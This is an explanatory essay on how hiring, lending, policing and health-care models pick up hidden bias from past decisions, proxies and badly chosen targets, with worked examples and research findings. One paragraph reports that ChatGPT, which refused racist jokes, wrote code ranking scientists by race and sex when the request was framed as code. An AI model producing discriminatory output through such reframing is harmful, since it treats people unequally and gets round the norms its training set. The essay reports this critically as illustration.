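# Hidden Bias in Training Data and Discriminatory AI in Organisations That Prohibit Discrimination

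## What hidden bias in training data means

Hidden bias in training data is unintended unequal treatment of groups, recorded in the data from which a machine-learning model learns. Suppose an employer sincerely bans discrimination. Its staff delete sex from the company's records, train a model on past hiring decisions, and use it to rank new applicants. The model ranks women lower than equally able men, although nobody has broken the rule and the model had no record of anyone's sex. The first place to look for the cause is the past hiring decisions.

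### How past decisions become scores

Training data are the past examples from which a model learns to make predictions. Here, each example is one former applicant. Features are the pieces of information about that person that the model receives as input, such as years of experience, a degree or a postcode. Each example also has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give, either "hired" or "rejected".

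A simple model assigns every feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, which the employer reads as the chance that an applicant would be labelled "hired". The weights start out arbitrary, so the first scores are poor. The training program compares each score with the example's label, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over the examples until further adjustments stop helping. Suppose managers hired 60 of 100 past applicants with unbroken work histories and 30 of 100 who had a two-year gap. If nothing else in the records accounts for the difference, new applicants will get scores near 0.6 without a gap and near 0.3 with one. The scores will be the same whether the managers had sound reasons for marking applicants down for a gap or disliked what they took it to mean, because the labels are the same in both cases.

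A model's target is the quantity its builders set it to predict. Here, the target is whether the employer's managers would have said yes. The employer cares about who would do the job well, and the target matches that only as far as the managers judged well.

A gap in employment may also be a proxy, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about a protected characteristic (a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination). If more women than men have taken time out to raise children, the gap partly stands in for sex. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, a paper from the US advocacy coalition the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, gives ZIP codes as an example. They carry a good deal of information about race because American neighbourhoods remain racially segregated. The employer's model is blind, meaning it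 receives no protected characteristics as features, but it can still learn from proxies.

Hidden bias does not necessarily make a model worse than the people it replaces. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights acknowledges that a tool that measures skill accurately might be preferable to a person prone to stereotypes. The tool in the example, however, measures past approval rather than skill.

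### Implicit bias and the test for it

The managers would deny favouring men, and they might be sincere. Implicit bias, often called subconscious or unconscious bias, is a tendency to judge groups differently without noticing or endorsing it. The psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji introduced the idea of implicit attitudes in 1995, by analogy with memory. Someone who has just seen a list of animals is more likely to complete "PAN" as "panda" than as "pancake", even if they cannot recall the list.

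How far such bias is unconscious remains an open question. Ratliff and Smith (2024) point out in *The Implicit Association Test* that people can partly predict their own test results. They would rather define implicit bias by a lack of intention. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick keep the word "unconscious" but define implicit bias as an unconscious effect of group cues on behaviour, and argue that it should not be equated with a test score.

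The test is usually the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words and pictures. In the version on age, faces and words appear on a screen one at a time. In one block, the participant presses "E" for an old face or a positive word, and "I" for a young face or a negative word. In another block the faces swap keys, so that young faces go with positive words. The score is the difference between the average times for correct responses in the two blocks, standardised so that fast and slow participants can be compared. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds when "young" shares a key with "good", and 850 when "old" does, gets a score that counts as an implicit preference for the young. The reasoning is that people sort faster when two things they already associate share a key.

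Ratliff and Smith report that about 67 per cent of visitors to Project Implicit, the website that hosts the test, show some preference for White people over Black people. The share is 73 per cent among White visitors and 41 per cent among Black visitors. The visitors are volunteers, so the percentages do not describe any country's population.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Researchers mainly disagree about whether a person's score predicts their behaviour well. They measure this with a correlation, r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the score accounts for.

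In the first large meta-analysis, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009) combined 122 research reports and found a favourable result, with an average r of .274 across all topics. For race it was .236, about twice the figure for self-reported attitudes. In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) repeated the analysis for race and ethnicity with newer studies and broader inclusion criteria. They found .15 for race and .14 overall, against .12 overall for explicit measures such as questionnaires, and concluded that the IAT was a poor predictor of everything except brain activity. The two race figures correspond to roughly 5.6 and 2.2 per cent of the variation.

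In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) attributed most of the difference between the 2009 and 2013 results to which correlations each team had included. The 2013 analysis included 33 correlations between race IATs and behaviour toward White people, which averaged about zero. Under the 2009 inclusion rules, the 2013 data gave a correlation of .204 for race. They also argued that small correlations matter when a bias affects many people or the same person many times. Using r = .148 and figures from New York, they calculated that the gap between police stops of Black and White people would shrink by 9,976 stops a year if every officer scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above it. Oswald's team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the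 effects were small and "of unknown societal significance".

The police calculation assumes that lowering the scores would change conduct, which a correlation cannot establish. In *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) pooled 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, of attempts to change such scores. The procedures changed the scores, though often weakly. They hardly changed behaviour, and the changes in scores did not account for the changes in behaviour that did occur. This casts doubt on whether retraining associations would cure discrimination. It is weaker evidence that associations have no effect on behaviour, since most of the studies used a single brief session, and a slight, short-lived change in associations might be too small to affect conduct noticeably.

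Later work has mostly found that how well the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predicts behaviour depends on the methods used. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) covered 217 reports and 36,071 people. The average correlation was .37 in studies whose methods best suited the question and .02 in those whose methods suited it worst, and most studies were far too small to detect the effects being tested. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared the IAT with three other indirect measures in more than 100,000 volunteers. A variant that tests associations with the stigmatised group alone predicted best, which fits the near-zero results for behaviour toward White people. However, the outcomes were self-reports, not observed decisions.

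The newest evidence comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) describes laboratory tests of discriminatory behaviour on 2,114 White Americans. Self-reports explained about 45 per cent of the variance in behaviour, and indirect measures explained about another 2.5 per cent. Researchers on both sides welcomed part of the result. The 45 per cent figure is much larger than any in the older literature, presumably in part because the analysis corrects for measurement error.

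*Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) finds no evidence that the IAT measures anything distinct from attitudes people can report. *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (Replication Index, 2025) adds that the adversarial collaboration included no critic of the test who was trained in psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement.

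Given this evidence, an employer would learn very little by testing one manager. The test's own developers say that a person who retakes it gets a noticeably different score (scores from the two sittings correlate at about .5 to .6) and that using it to identify people likely to discriminate risks many errors.

Training data can carry bias whether or not the IAT works, because labels record decisions, which researchers can study directly. In a matched-application test, they send employers applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compare the replies. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* reports that racial discrimination in US hiring, measured by pooling the results of such experiments, has stayed roughly constant since the late 1980s, while openly prejudiced answers in surveys have declined. The experiments establish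 that employers decide unequally, but not whether the people deciding knew they were doing so.

### Bias in people and bias in institutions

Hidden bias in training data can come from a company's rules as well as from its managers' minds. Imagine two firms that each considered 100 men and 100 women last year, and each hired 50 of the men and 30 of the women. At the first, managers read women's applications less generously without noticing. At the second, managers treated every application alike, but a company rule required five years of unbroken employment, and fewer women could meet it. The labels have the same gap at both firms, so an analyst can't identify the cause from them alone. An analyst whose data also includes good features might tell the firms apart, because the gap at the second should disappear among applicants with the same work history. A course on implicit bias for managers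 would not reduce the gap at the second firm.

The two sources may be less distinct than they are in the example. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* presents a model called the "bias of crowds", in which IAT scores mostly reflect a person's surroundings. When a class retakes the test at the end of a semester, the most and least biased students may have changed places, but the class average barely changes. County averages also correlate with local racial disparities much more strongly than individual scores correlate with individual conduct. One would expect this if unequal surroundings shape the associations, though a county's history could also have produced the scores and the disparities separately.

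The same essay compares minds with language models, which pick up regularities from text. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the chatbot refused to tell racist jokes. Such refusals come largely from alignment training, a later stage that fits a language model to human norms and preferences, including norms against discrimination. Yet when the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for code to judge from race and sex whether someone would be a good scientist, the code accepted only white men. One anecdote about a 2022 system is poor evidence about current ones, but it illustrates how a rule against saying something can leave the underlying association in place.

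### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the impact ratio

In law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, while disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice burdens one group more than others without adequate justification. The second firm's rule about unbroken employment could be an example of disparate impact if the job does not really require it.

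A US housing case shows that such bias can arise with little malice. SafeRent Solutions sold landlords a score for prospective tenants. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the score did not account for the roughly 73 per cent of rent that housing authorities pay for tenants with housing vouchers, so those tenants looked poorer than they were. Black and Hispanic people are overrepresented among voucher holders. The parties settled for almost $2.3 million.

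The usual first measure of such a burden is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Both imaginary firms hired 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, so the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule in 1978 US federal employment guidance, a ratio below 0.8 indicates "adverse impact". Such a ratio is a reason to look closer, but it does not prove illegality and can arise by chance when there are few applicants.

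The ratio also shows why the small correlations in the IAT dispute can matter. Greenwald and colleagues calculate that if two groups are the same size and half of all applicants succeed, a ratio of exactly 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of only .111 between group and outcome. The rule can also miss disparities in refusals. A lender that approves 99 per cent of one group and 98 per cent of another has a ratio of 0.99, though it refuses the second group twice as often. If people had to pass 25 such decisions in a row, the share who failed at least once would be about 17 percentage points higher in the second group.

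### What a policy forbids and what it leaves alone

A typical anti-discrimination policy prohibits disparate treatment. Managers may not deliberately favour or disfavour a group, and nobody may use a protected characteristic to reach a decision. The employer in the opening example complied with both rules. Such a policy usually does not require anyone to examine where the labels came from, including which managers approved applicants, what information they had, and whether the applicants they rejected would have done the job well.

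A check on outcomes compares selection rates between groups, regardless of intent. An employer that obeys its policy can still fail the check, as this one did. If one manager favours men and another favours women, both break the policy, but their biases can cancel out in the totals, letting the employer pass the check. Because this employer deleted sex from its records, it can no longer calculate the ratio of selection rates unless it keeps that information somewhere the model cannot access.

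Bias can enter at collection, when the examples under-represent a group or when the organisation has outcomes only for the people it accepted, which researchers call selective labels. It can enter at labelling, when errors in the labels affect one group more than another (label bias). It can also enter at analysis, when the builders choose a target, features or a cut-off score that disadvantages one group in a way the job does not justify.

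## How past judgements become biased training data

*Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by the machine learning researcher Barocas and the lawyer Selbst (2016), gave the standard account of how a model can discriminate without anyone intending it. Barocas and Selbst went through each step of building a model and looked for choices that could disadvantage a group. The division into collection, labelling and analysis is a condensed version of their steps. The law professors Kim and Eisler (2026) still cite the article for these mechanisms.

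Barocas and Selbst also considered deliberate abuse, in which an employer could search for obscure proxies to hide its prejudice. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), a summary for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, they treat this as the lesser worry. Discrimination is already so hard to prove in court that a prejudiced employer would gain little from hiding it this way.

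### Collection: too few examples of one group

Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a bank whose model gives women lower credit scores. One possible reason is that fewer women applied for loans in the past. When most of the examples are men, predicting men's repayment accurately reduces the model's total error most. The model may then underrate women even if the women in the data repaid more often than the men.

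A small invented data set shows how this can happen. Suppose it covers 900 men and 100 women, and the only feature is whether the borrower works part-time. Of the 100 part-time men, 60 repaid, and of the 800 full-time men, 720 did. Fifty of the women work part-time and 50 full-time, and 45 in each group repaid. The repayment rate was 90 per cent for women and about 87 per cent for men. But 105 of the 150 part-time borrowers repaid, so the model scores every part-time borrower at 0.7, and it scores every full-time borrower at 0.9. The average score is 0.80 for women and 0.88 for men.

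Every label in this example is correct. Doubling the data in the same proportions would leave the part-time score at 0.7, but adding women would raise it. With 900 women who behaved like these 100, the score would be about 0.85. This is why the ICO says that collecting more data on a minority can make a model both more accurate and more equal, although the bank must then hold more personal information about those people.

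*Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) measures under-representation by dividing a group's share of the training data by its share of the population. If half of the bank's potential customers are women, the ratio for women is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, where 1 would mean proportional representation. A low ratio does not have to cause harm. The shortage of women would hardly have mattered if part-time work had meant the same thing for both sexes.

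In hiring, a shortage of data on a group may itself be a product of discrimination, because an employer that turned the group away has few records of its members at work. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a firm with a few excellent older employees whose credentials differ from those of its many excellent younger ones. A model trained to identify good employees from this data will mostly learn what distinguishes the good young ones.

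### Selective labels: outcomes that nobody observed

A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Similarly, an employer doesn't learn how the people it rejected would have performed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) treats such selective labels as a special case of sample selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people in a data set differ systematically from the people of interest.

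The usual correction for a skewed sample is to give extra weight to the kinds of people it under-represents. That fails if the lender refused everyone of a certain kind, because the sample then includes none of them. It also fails if loan officers relied on something they never wrote down, such as an impression from an interview. Of two applicants with identical files, the one who got the loan may then have been more likely to repay. A lender that adjusts its model until the error rates for men and women match among past borrowers can't be sure that they match among all applicants.

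Disagreement between decision-makers can partly make up for missing outcomes. Suppose two loan officers are randomly assigned similar groups of applicants, and one approves 90% while the other approves 60%. The lenient officer's borrowers include people the strict officer would have refused, so their repayments give some idea of how the strict officer's rejected applicants would have done. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used a similar approach in New York City, where defendants are assigned to bail judges almost at random. Pretrial misconduct can be observed only among defendants the judges release. By correcting for the missing outcomes, the researchers built models that removed the discrimination they had measured and also predicted misconduct more accurately.

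Few employers assign applicants to managers at random, and the method gives no direct evidence about people every decision-maker would reject. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* focuses on cases where the experts agree. One option is to use their shared judgement in place of the missing outcome. This adds useful information if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, it adds that prejudice to the data.

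The gap can also sustain itself. Ahmad and colleagues treat feedback as a separate category, in which a model's outputs shape the data that later models learn from. When a lender refuses people based on a model's score, applicants the model underrates get no loans, so they never make the repayments that would correct it.

### Labelling: past decisions as the right answer

A model trained on wrong labels learns to reproduce them, however large or representative the sample is. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer that has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions may learn to score applicants with such degrees lower. They make the same point about performance ratings. If supervisors rate disabled employees below colleagues who do equally good work, a model trained on those ratings will learn to predict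 that disabled employees perform worse.

The Jotwell review of their article describes a British case from long before modern machine learning. St George's Hospital in London used a computer program to sort applicants to its medical school. The program reproduced the admissions staff's decisions with 90 to 95 per cent fidelity, so it would have counted as a success by that measure, but it also reproduced their bias.

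Performance ratings have an apparent advantage over hiring decisions as labels, because they come from watching people work. A model trained on them can still suffer from both label bias, because supervisors may be biased, and selective labels, because ratings exist only for people the firm hired.

Labels can contain mistakes without being biased. If screeners overlook one in five suitable applicants in every group, the labels are less informative but do not favour any group.

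### One set of labels, several outcomes

Suppose groups A and B each had 1,000 past applicants, of whom 500 were suited to the job. Screeners marked 90 per cent of the suited people in A as good, but only 70 per cent of those in B. They never marked an unsuited person as good. The labels therefore record 450 good applicants in A and 350 in B, or 45 and 35 per cent. The impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.78, just under the four-fifths threshold, even though half of each group was suited to the job.

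Now suppose that the features reveal both suitability and group. The best prediction for any kind of applicant is the share of similar past applicants whom the screeners marked as good. The model therefore scores suited people in A at 0.9, suited people in B at 0.7 and everyone else at 0.

The employer uses this model on 2,000 new applicants with the same make-up, and the result depends on how the employer turns scores into decisions. If it has 500 interview places and fills them from the top of the ranking, every place goes to group A. If it has 800 places, all 500 suited people in A get one and the other 300 go to B. If it interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, all 1,000 suited people get an interview and the gap disappears.

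| Who gets through | From A | From B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as good by the past screeners | 450 | 350 | 0.78 |
| Top 500 scores | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 800 scores | 500 | 300 | 0.60 |
| Every score above 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |

The same label bias can grow until it excludes a whole group, or disappear, depending on whether the employer ranks applicants or uses a cut-off, a choice it may regard as administrative. Ranking excludes group B here because there are few places and every suited member of B scores modestly lower than every suited member of A. The biased human screeners still let 350 members of B through. The cut-off works well because the bias was too weak to push suited people in B below 0.5. If the screeners had recognised only 40 per cent of them, the same cut-off would have excluded them all.

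An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because builders usually test a model on examples they held back from training, and the same screeners labelled those too. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, warns that models trained on tainted examples can appear to perform well under standard evaluation. In this example, the test even favours the biased model. A common measure is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between score and label, so lower is better. The biased model's error is 0.075. A model that correctly scored every suited person at 1 and every unsuited person at 0 would have an error of 0.10, because its scores would not match the labels of the 200 suited people whom the screeners had missed, 150 of them in group B.

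### Analysis: choosing the features and the target

Even when the training examples are sound, builders can disadvantage a group through the features they choose. Employers often give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which may say little about skill at the job. Barocas and Selbst point out that members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities at lower rates, so an employer that relies on reputation will overlook more of the able people in those groups. More detailed information could identify these applicants, and some companies have diversified their workforces by seeking it out, but it is far more expensive to obtain than the name of a university.

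The choice of target can matter even more. Employers want the "best" candidates, but no database records who is best, so builders have to choose something measurable, such as sales or length of service. Each choice may affect groups differently.

The clearest study of a badly chosen target comes from health care. Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to identify patients who might benefit. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used products. The researchers had the software's inputs and target and the patients' later medical records, as well as the outputs, which are usually all that outside researchers can examine.

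The main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The software did not use race, but at the 97th percentile Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score.

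The bias arose because the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty in getting to appointments, discrimination and distrust of the health system. Whatever the reasons, patients who had received less care got lower scores, which made them less likely to be offered additional care.

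The software was good at predicting spending, which its makers had built it to do. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a check against spending would have found hardly any racial bias. Unlike the biased screeners' labels, which contained mistakes, the spending records used as labels here were accurate, but they did not measure need.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race. The first predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The researchers then compared the patients each model placed in its top 3 per cent.

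| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group then accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. Predicting costs was therefore defensible, and it was standard in the industry.

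The study's best-known figure is larger and comes from a simulation, in which the Black share of patients above the automatic cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. It used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, information that no model would have in advance, so the figure is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what a new target would achieve.

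Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2 per cent. Having a person review a model's output does not seem to guarantee that they will notice its errors.

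The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect guide to who would benefit from extra care, so the new target could also have faults. Still, changing only the target removed most of the disparity, which is unusually direct evidence of its cause.

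### When biased data favour the disadvantaged group

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, the more biased the people who produced the training data were against a group, the more the model favours that group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It is an exception to "bias in, bias out", the phrase people often use to sum up these problems.

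Their main example is police searches. An officer sees a pedestrian's recorded characteristics, X, and things that never enter the data, U, such as how nervous the person seems. R is 1 if the person is Black and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 otherwise. The officer searches when the expected value of Y, given all this information, is at least c − τR, where c is the cost of a search and τ is the strength of the officer's bias. A biased officer therefore searches Black pedestrians on weaker grounds.

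A model then learns to predict contraband from the searches that took place. Officers search people who seem suspicious, so the people in the data are more likely to carry contraband than others with the same recorded characteristics, and the model overestimates risk. But an officer with a strong bias searches Black pedestrians almost regardless of how they behave. The Black pedestrians in the data are then more like Black pedestrians in general, and fewer of the searches find contraband. Rambachan and Roth prove that the model's risk estimate for Black people never rises as the bias τ increases, and that the estimate for White people does not change.

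The same logic applies in lending, except that the biased threshold is higher instead of lower. Suppose applicants in groups A and B have identical files. In each group, a third have a 0.9 chance of repaying, a third 0.7 and a third 0.5, and only the loan officer can tell them apart, by interviewing them. The officer lends to members of A whose chance is at least 0.6, but requires 0.8 from members of B. The borrowers from A then repay at an average rate of 0.8, while those from B repay at 0.9 because only the strongest applicants got loans. A model that is given group membership and trained on these repayments will score B above A, though the true average is 0.7 for both groups.

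This depends on what the model predicts. If the lender trains it on the officer's decisions, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.33, because the officer approved two thirds of A and one third of B. If the lender trains it on repayment but counts every refused applicant as having failed to repay, the scores are 0.53 and 0.30. In both cases the model inherits the bias, consistent with the slogan. Rambachan and Roth prove both results in general.

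Reversal also requires the officer to know something that is missing from the data. If the files contained everything the officer learned in the interviews, the model could account for it, and the higher bar for B would no longer inflate B's scores. Reversal also depends on the kind of bias. Rambachan and Roth assume that the decision-maker judges individuals well but, for whatever reason, holds one group to a different standard. Suppose instead that the officer cannot judge applicants from B and approves them at random. Borrowers from B would then repay at a rate of 0.7 and borrowers from A at 0.8, so the model would favour A. An officer who tried to help B by lending to all its applicants would produce the same scores. Rambachan and Roth therefore warn that data from an affirmative action policy could lead a model to disadvantage the group the policy was meant to help.

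They also assume that outcomes are recorded without bias, which is more plausible for loan repayments than for performance at work. A manager who hires only exceptional women might also underrate them afterwards, and the two biases would pull a model in opposite directions. A reversal is not necessarily fair either. The lender in the example would overestimate how likely both groups are to repay, especially B, and some members of B would get loans they could not repay.

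The proofs establish what can happen, and a simulation based on New York police stops illustrates it, but neither shows how often it happens in practice. The frequency probably differs between hiring and lending. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers reporting that developers of hiring models commonly use the human decision as the label, and a model trained this way inherits the bias in those decisions. Reversal is more likely when a lender trains its model on repayment, provided that it does not count the people it refused as defaulters.

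## What happens when race and sex are removed from the data

Organisations that want to keep bias out of a model usually start by deleting race and sex from its features. Goldman Sachs cited this precaution in 2019, when critics accused the Apple Card, which it ran with Apple, of discriminating against women. One woman had been refused a higher credit limit, although her husband had a worse credit record and a limit 20 times hers. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, the bank replied that "we do not know your gender or marital status", and New York's financial regulator found no breach of fair-lending law. One couple's credit limits are not enough to establish that the model was biased. But a model can put women at a disadvantage even without data on applicants' sex, so the bank's reply does not rule out bias.

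Computer scientists call removing race and sex from the data "fairness through unawareness". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject it because there are ways to predict a protected characteristic from other features, known as redundant encodings. The best-known example is redlining, in which lenders refuse to serve neighbourhoods where most residents are Black. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, warned that months or years of online activity, taken as a whole, may reveal someone's group even if nobody has noticed the pattern.

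### One proxy in the hiring example

The earlier example of biased screeners shows how much damage a single proxy can do. In each group, 500 of the 1,000 past applicants were suited to the job. The screeners rated 450 of the suited applicants in group A as good, but only 350 in group B. A model that received group membership therefore scored suited people at 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B, and all 500 interview places went to group A.

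Suppose the employer hides each applicant's group from the model, and the remaining features show who is suited but give no information about group. The model then scores every suited person at 0.8, because the screeners marked 800 of the 1,000 suited applicants as good. Among 2,000 new applicants with the same make-up, 1,000 suited people tie for 500 places. If the employer breaks the tie at random, each group gets 250 places on average. Hiding the group therefore removes the bias from the result, even though the labels have not been corrected.

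Next, add one more feature, such as having played a particular sport at school. Eighty per cent of A and 20 per cent of B played it, and suited people were no likelier to have played than unsuited ones. The model's new scores follow from the screeners' old marks:

| Suited past applicants | From A | From B | Marked as good | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played the sport | 400 | 100 | 360 + 70 = 430 | 430 / 500 = 0.86 |
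| Did not play | 100 | 400 | 90 + 280 = 370 | 370 / 500 = 0.74 |

Suited players now outrank suited non-players. There are 500 suited players among the new applicants, so they take every place, 400 from A and 100 from B. The selection rates are 40 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, compared with 0.78 for the human screeners.

Hiding the group still helped B, which got 100 places instead of none. But when places go to the top of a ranking, even a slight bias in the labels is enough to produce this split. If the screeners had marked 81 per cent of suited people in A and 80 per cent in B, players would still outrank non-players, as long as the model had enough data to detect the difference.

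### Many weak proxies

Deleting the sport would restore the even split, so an employer might hope to find and remove the proxies. That gets harder as the number of features grows. Suppose 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B have a certain feature. A guess at an applicant's group based on this feature alone would be right 60 per cent of the time. With 11 such features, unrelated to one another within each group, a guess based on what most of them suggest would be right 75 per cent of the time. With 101, it would be right about 98 per cent of the time, although none of the features looks suspicious by itself.

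If the model has enough data to use these features fully, the 500 places go as follows.

| What the model receives besides suitability | From A | From B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 250 | 1.00 |
| One feature (60% of A, 40% of B) | 300 | 200 | 0.67 |
| Eleven such features | 377 | 123 | 0.33 |
| 101 such features | 490 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Group membership itself | 500 | 0 | 0 |

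Real features overlap, so 101 of them would carry less information than 101 independent ones. Still, *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that a model can reconstruct borrowers' gender from ordinary features, such as credit limits, in a Taiwanese data set on credit default. The information is therefore available, but whether a credit model uses it depends on whether gender helps to predict the target.

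### When a proxy becomes discrimination

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, build their definition of proxy discrimination on that condition. They define it as a kind of disparate impact in which a neutral practice is useful at least partly because it burdens a protected group. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have such a variant in the family. Membership is a proxy for genes because it would probably stop predicting claims if the model also received everyone's genetic risk.

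Prince and Schwarcz do not think the insurer would be using membership as a proxy for race, even though most of the people paying more would be Black. Membership would predict claims equally well in a model that included race, assuming that variables such as income and access to health care explain any racial difference in life expectancy. The harm to Black customers would be ordinary disparate impact.

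The school sport meets their definition. Once the model receives group membership, the sport adds nothing to its predictions, because the screeners marked 90 per cent of suited people in group A as good whether or not they had played. An important difference from the insurer's example is that genes affect the risk of cancer, whereas membership of group B predicts only what biased screeners would decide.

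According to Prince and Schwarcz, people rarely discriminate by proxy unintentionally, and checking for obvious proxies such as ZIP codes usually prevents it. In machine learning, they consider unintentional proxy discrimination almost inevitable when a forbidden characteristic helps to predict the target and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. The training program searches for whatever correlates with the target, so banning an intuitive proxy leads it to a less intuitive one. The law article *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on proxy power. A cap that applied to one variable at a time would miss the 101 weak features in the table.

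### Why rules about inputs do little for credit prices

In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) tried removing proxies from a simulated mortgage lender's data. They used mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990, which include race because US law requires mortgage lenders to report it. The records don't show who defaulted, so Gillis and Spiess simulated the defaults. They trained machine-learning models on 2,000 simulated borrowers, with about 50 variables each, and used them to predict the default risk of 2,000 more.

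The predicted risks differed between White, Black and Hispanic borrowers, and much of the difference remained when the researchers removed race from the data. *Big Data and Racial Bias* (Savchuk, 2019) reports that they then also removed the ten variables most strongly correlated with race, including education and property type, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Gillis and Spiess warn that these results illustrate a method and do not describe real mortgages. Their simulation also assumes that race has no direct effect on default, so any difference in risk between the groups comes from other variables. Deleting race could hardly have closed a gap of that kind. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a ban on inputs does not equalise prices. It does not establish whether the remaining gap is unjust, which depends on whether lenders should be able to charge borrowers more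 for having less education, for example.

Rules about inputs date from a time when people set the prices. A mortgage broker who meets a customer sees their race, so nobody can prove that the broker ignored it. A lender can guarantee that a model never receives it, but this does less to prevent discrimination when the model has so many other variables. Regulators could ban more variables, but they would need a principle for choosing them, such as excluding those with no logical connection to default. Gillis and Spiess point out that this relies on intuitions about what causes default, whereas machine learning selects variables for their predictive power. They would prefer that regulators test a model's prices before lenders use it.

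### Features that mean different things in different groups

Deleting race can also widen a gap between groups. Gillis and Spiess give the example of credit scores that treat loans from finance companies less favourably than loans from banks. If minority borrowers use finance companies more often, the score may understate how reliably they repay. A model that received race could give the score less weight for minority borrowers, but a model without race has to weigh it the same way for everyone.

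Here the harm comes from the model's lack of information about group membership, whereas a proxy does harm by giving the model that information. The bank's model in the earlier example also lacked this information, so it scored every part-time worker at 0.7, although part-time women repaid at a rate of 0.9 and part-time men at 0.6.

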